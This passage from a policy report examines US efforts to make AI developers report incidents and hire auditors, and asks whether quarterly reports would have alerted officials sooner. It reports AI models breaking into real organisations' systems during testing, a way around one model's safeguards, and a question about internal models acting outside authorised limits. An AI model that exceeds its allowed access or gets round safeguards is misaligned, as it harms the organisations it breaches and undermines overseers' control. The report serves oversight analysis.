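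The visa applications prompted the Force's first action. On 9 October it told all AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote, adding that they would not tolerate delays.

Curi and colleagues call this a mandate. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes it as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. But Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the Force has no statutory authority. The Force's statement cites no law or penalty and does not define "incident". It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the voluntary September accord.

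Press accounts also differ about who set the deadline for hiring auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* presents it as the task force's decision. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, writes that the companies agreed to it. The task force met with the six companies in the accord on 3 December, which fits both accounts. By 31 December, each company is supposed to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor its models. There is no penalty for missing the date, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Further dates in January cover standards for the companies' internal controls and reviews by their boards.

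The table compares these demands with other official actions from the same months.

| Action | Legal basis | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Civil or criminal penalties |
| Alabama attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI, August | State investigative powers | A court can enforce it |
| Letters from members of Congress, July to September | None, unless a committee issues a subpoena | Bad publicity |
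| Demand for immediate incident reports, October | None cited | Nothing specified |
| Deadline for hiring auditors, 31 December | The voluntary accord | Nothing specified |

Only the first two were legally binding. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has challenged the first by suing over the loss of access to Anthropic's models.

Companies may still heed the demands, because the government can put pressure on them in other ways, as the June export order showed. The Federal Trade Commission, which Ferguson chairs, can order companies to file special reports. BIS could also make the demand for incident reports binding by sending developers a survey under the Defense Production Act, although there is no public sign that it has. Until an agency uses such a power, a company that doesn't report an incident breaks no federal rule that the Force has named. State laws are narrower,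 but they do define an incident and set a deadline.

The Force may produce something more lasting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and ways around safeguards. The Force's work is due by 12 February 2027, 120 days after it adopted its charter on 15 October. Its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. As described so far, the system would cover what has gone wrong, which the 2023 order left out, but not planned training runs.

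### Whether quarterly reports would have been faster

BIS could have used its catch-all item to ask companies every quarter about incidents and dangerous discoveries. The table shows when it would have received the answers, assuming it sent its questions promptly and companies took the full 30 days to reply.

| Case | When officials learned | When BIS would have had a quarterly answer |
|---|---|---|
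| Mythos Preview | By mid-April 2026 | Mid-November 2025 for the planned run; mid-May 2026 for its hacking ability |
| Way around Fable 5's safeguards | By 12 June | Mid-August |
| Hugging Face breach | By 16 July | Mid-August |
| Medicare breach | September, in Australia | Mid-August, in Washington |
| Visa applications | 8 October | Mid-November |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | By 2 December | Mid-February 2027, or mid-November 2026 if the companies already knew by then |

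Quarterly reports would clearly have informed officials sooner only about the plan to train Mythos Preview, and only if the run was above the threshold. They might also have revealed the Medicare breach sooner, but they would have gone to the wrong government. In the other cases, a victim, a rival company or the developer told officials before a quarterly report would have reached them.

This is unsurprising, since most of the cases concern what a model did or discovered after at least some of its training. A government that wants to hear about such events needs to require that they be reported within days. Training reports serve a different purpose, which is to let a government know what is coming, and only the cases of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's research model really test that.

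### The cases that cannot be counted

These cases are a biased sample, because a case becomes known only if someone notices it and tells others. All five involve Anthropic or OpenAI. Their models may cause more trouble than other companies', or the two companies may search harder and publish more. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests.

The victims often did not notice. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the State Department and the Philadelphia police learned what had happened from Anthropic. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three other organisations. The two it managed to contact had not detected anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

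Anthropic had not noticed those three incidents either. The earliest happened in April, and the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Casar doubted that Anthropic's own systems would have caught them. If Hugging Face had been less alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to identify the attack, and Anthropic might not have started searching when it did. Anthropic's later and much larger search found only one more incident, bringing the total to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That result is fairly reassuring about Anthropic, but it is not evidence about companies that have not searched.

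The bias probably makes training reports seem less useful than they were. The victim of a break-in may eventually find traces of it on their computers, but a training run that the government never heard about has no victim to report it. If a developer trained a powerful model in 2026, used it only internally and kept quiet, the list of known cases would look the same. The cases are therefore good evidence that quarterly reports would have been too slow for incidents, but weak evidence that the government missed little about training.

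Companies could supply some of the missing numbers. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year one of its internal models had acted outside its authorised limits, and whether the company had told any government body. According to Casar, Anthropic's reply did not address the question.
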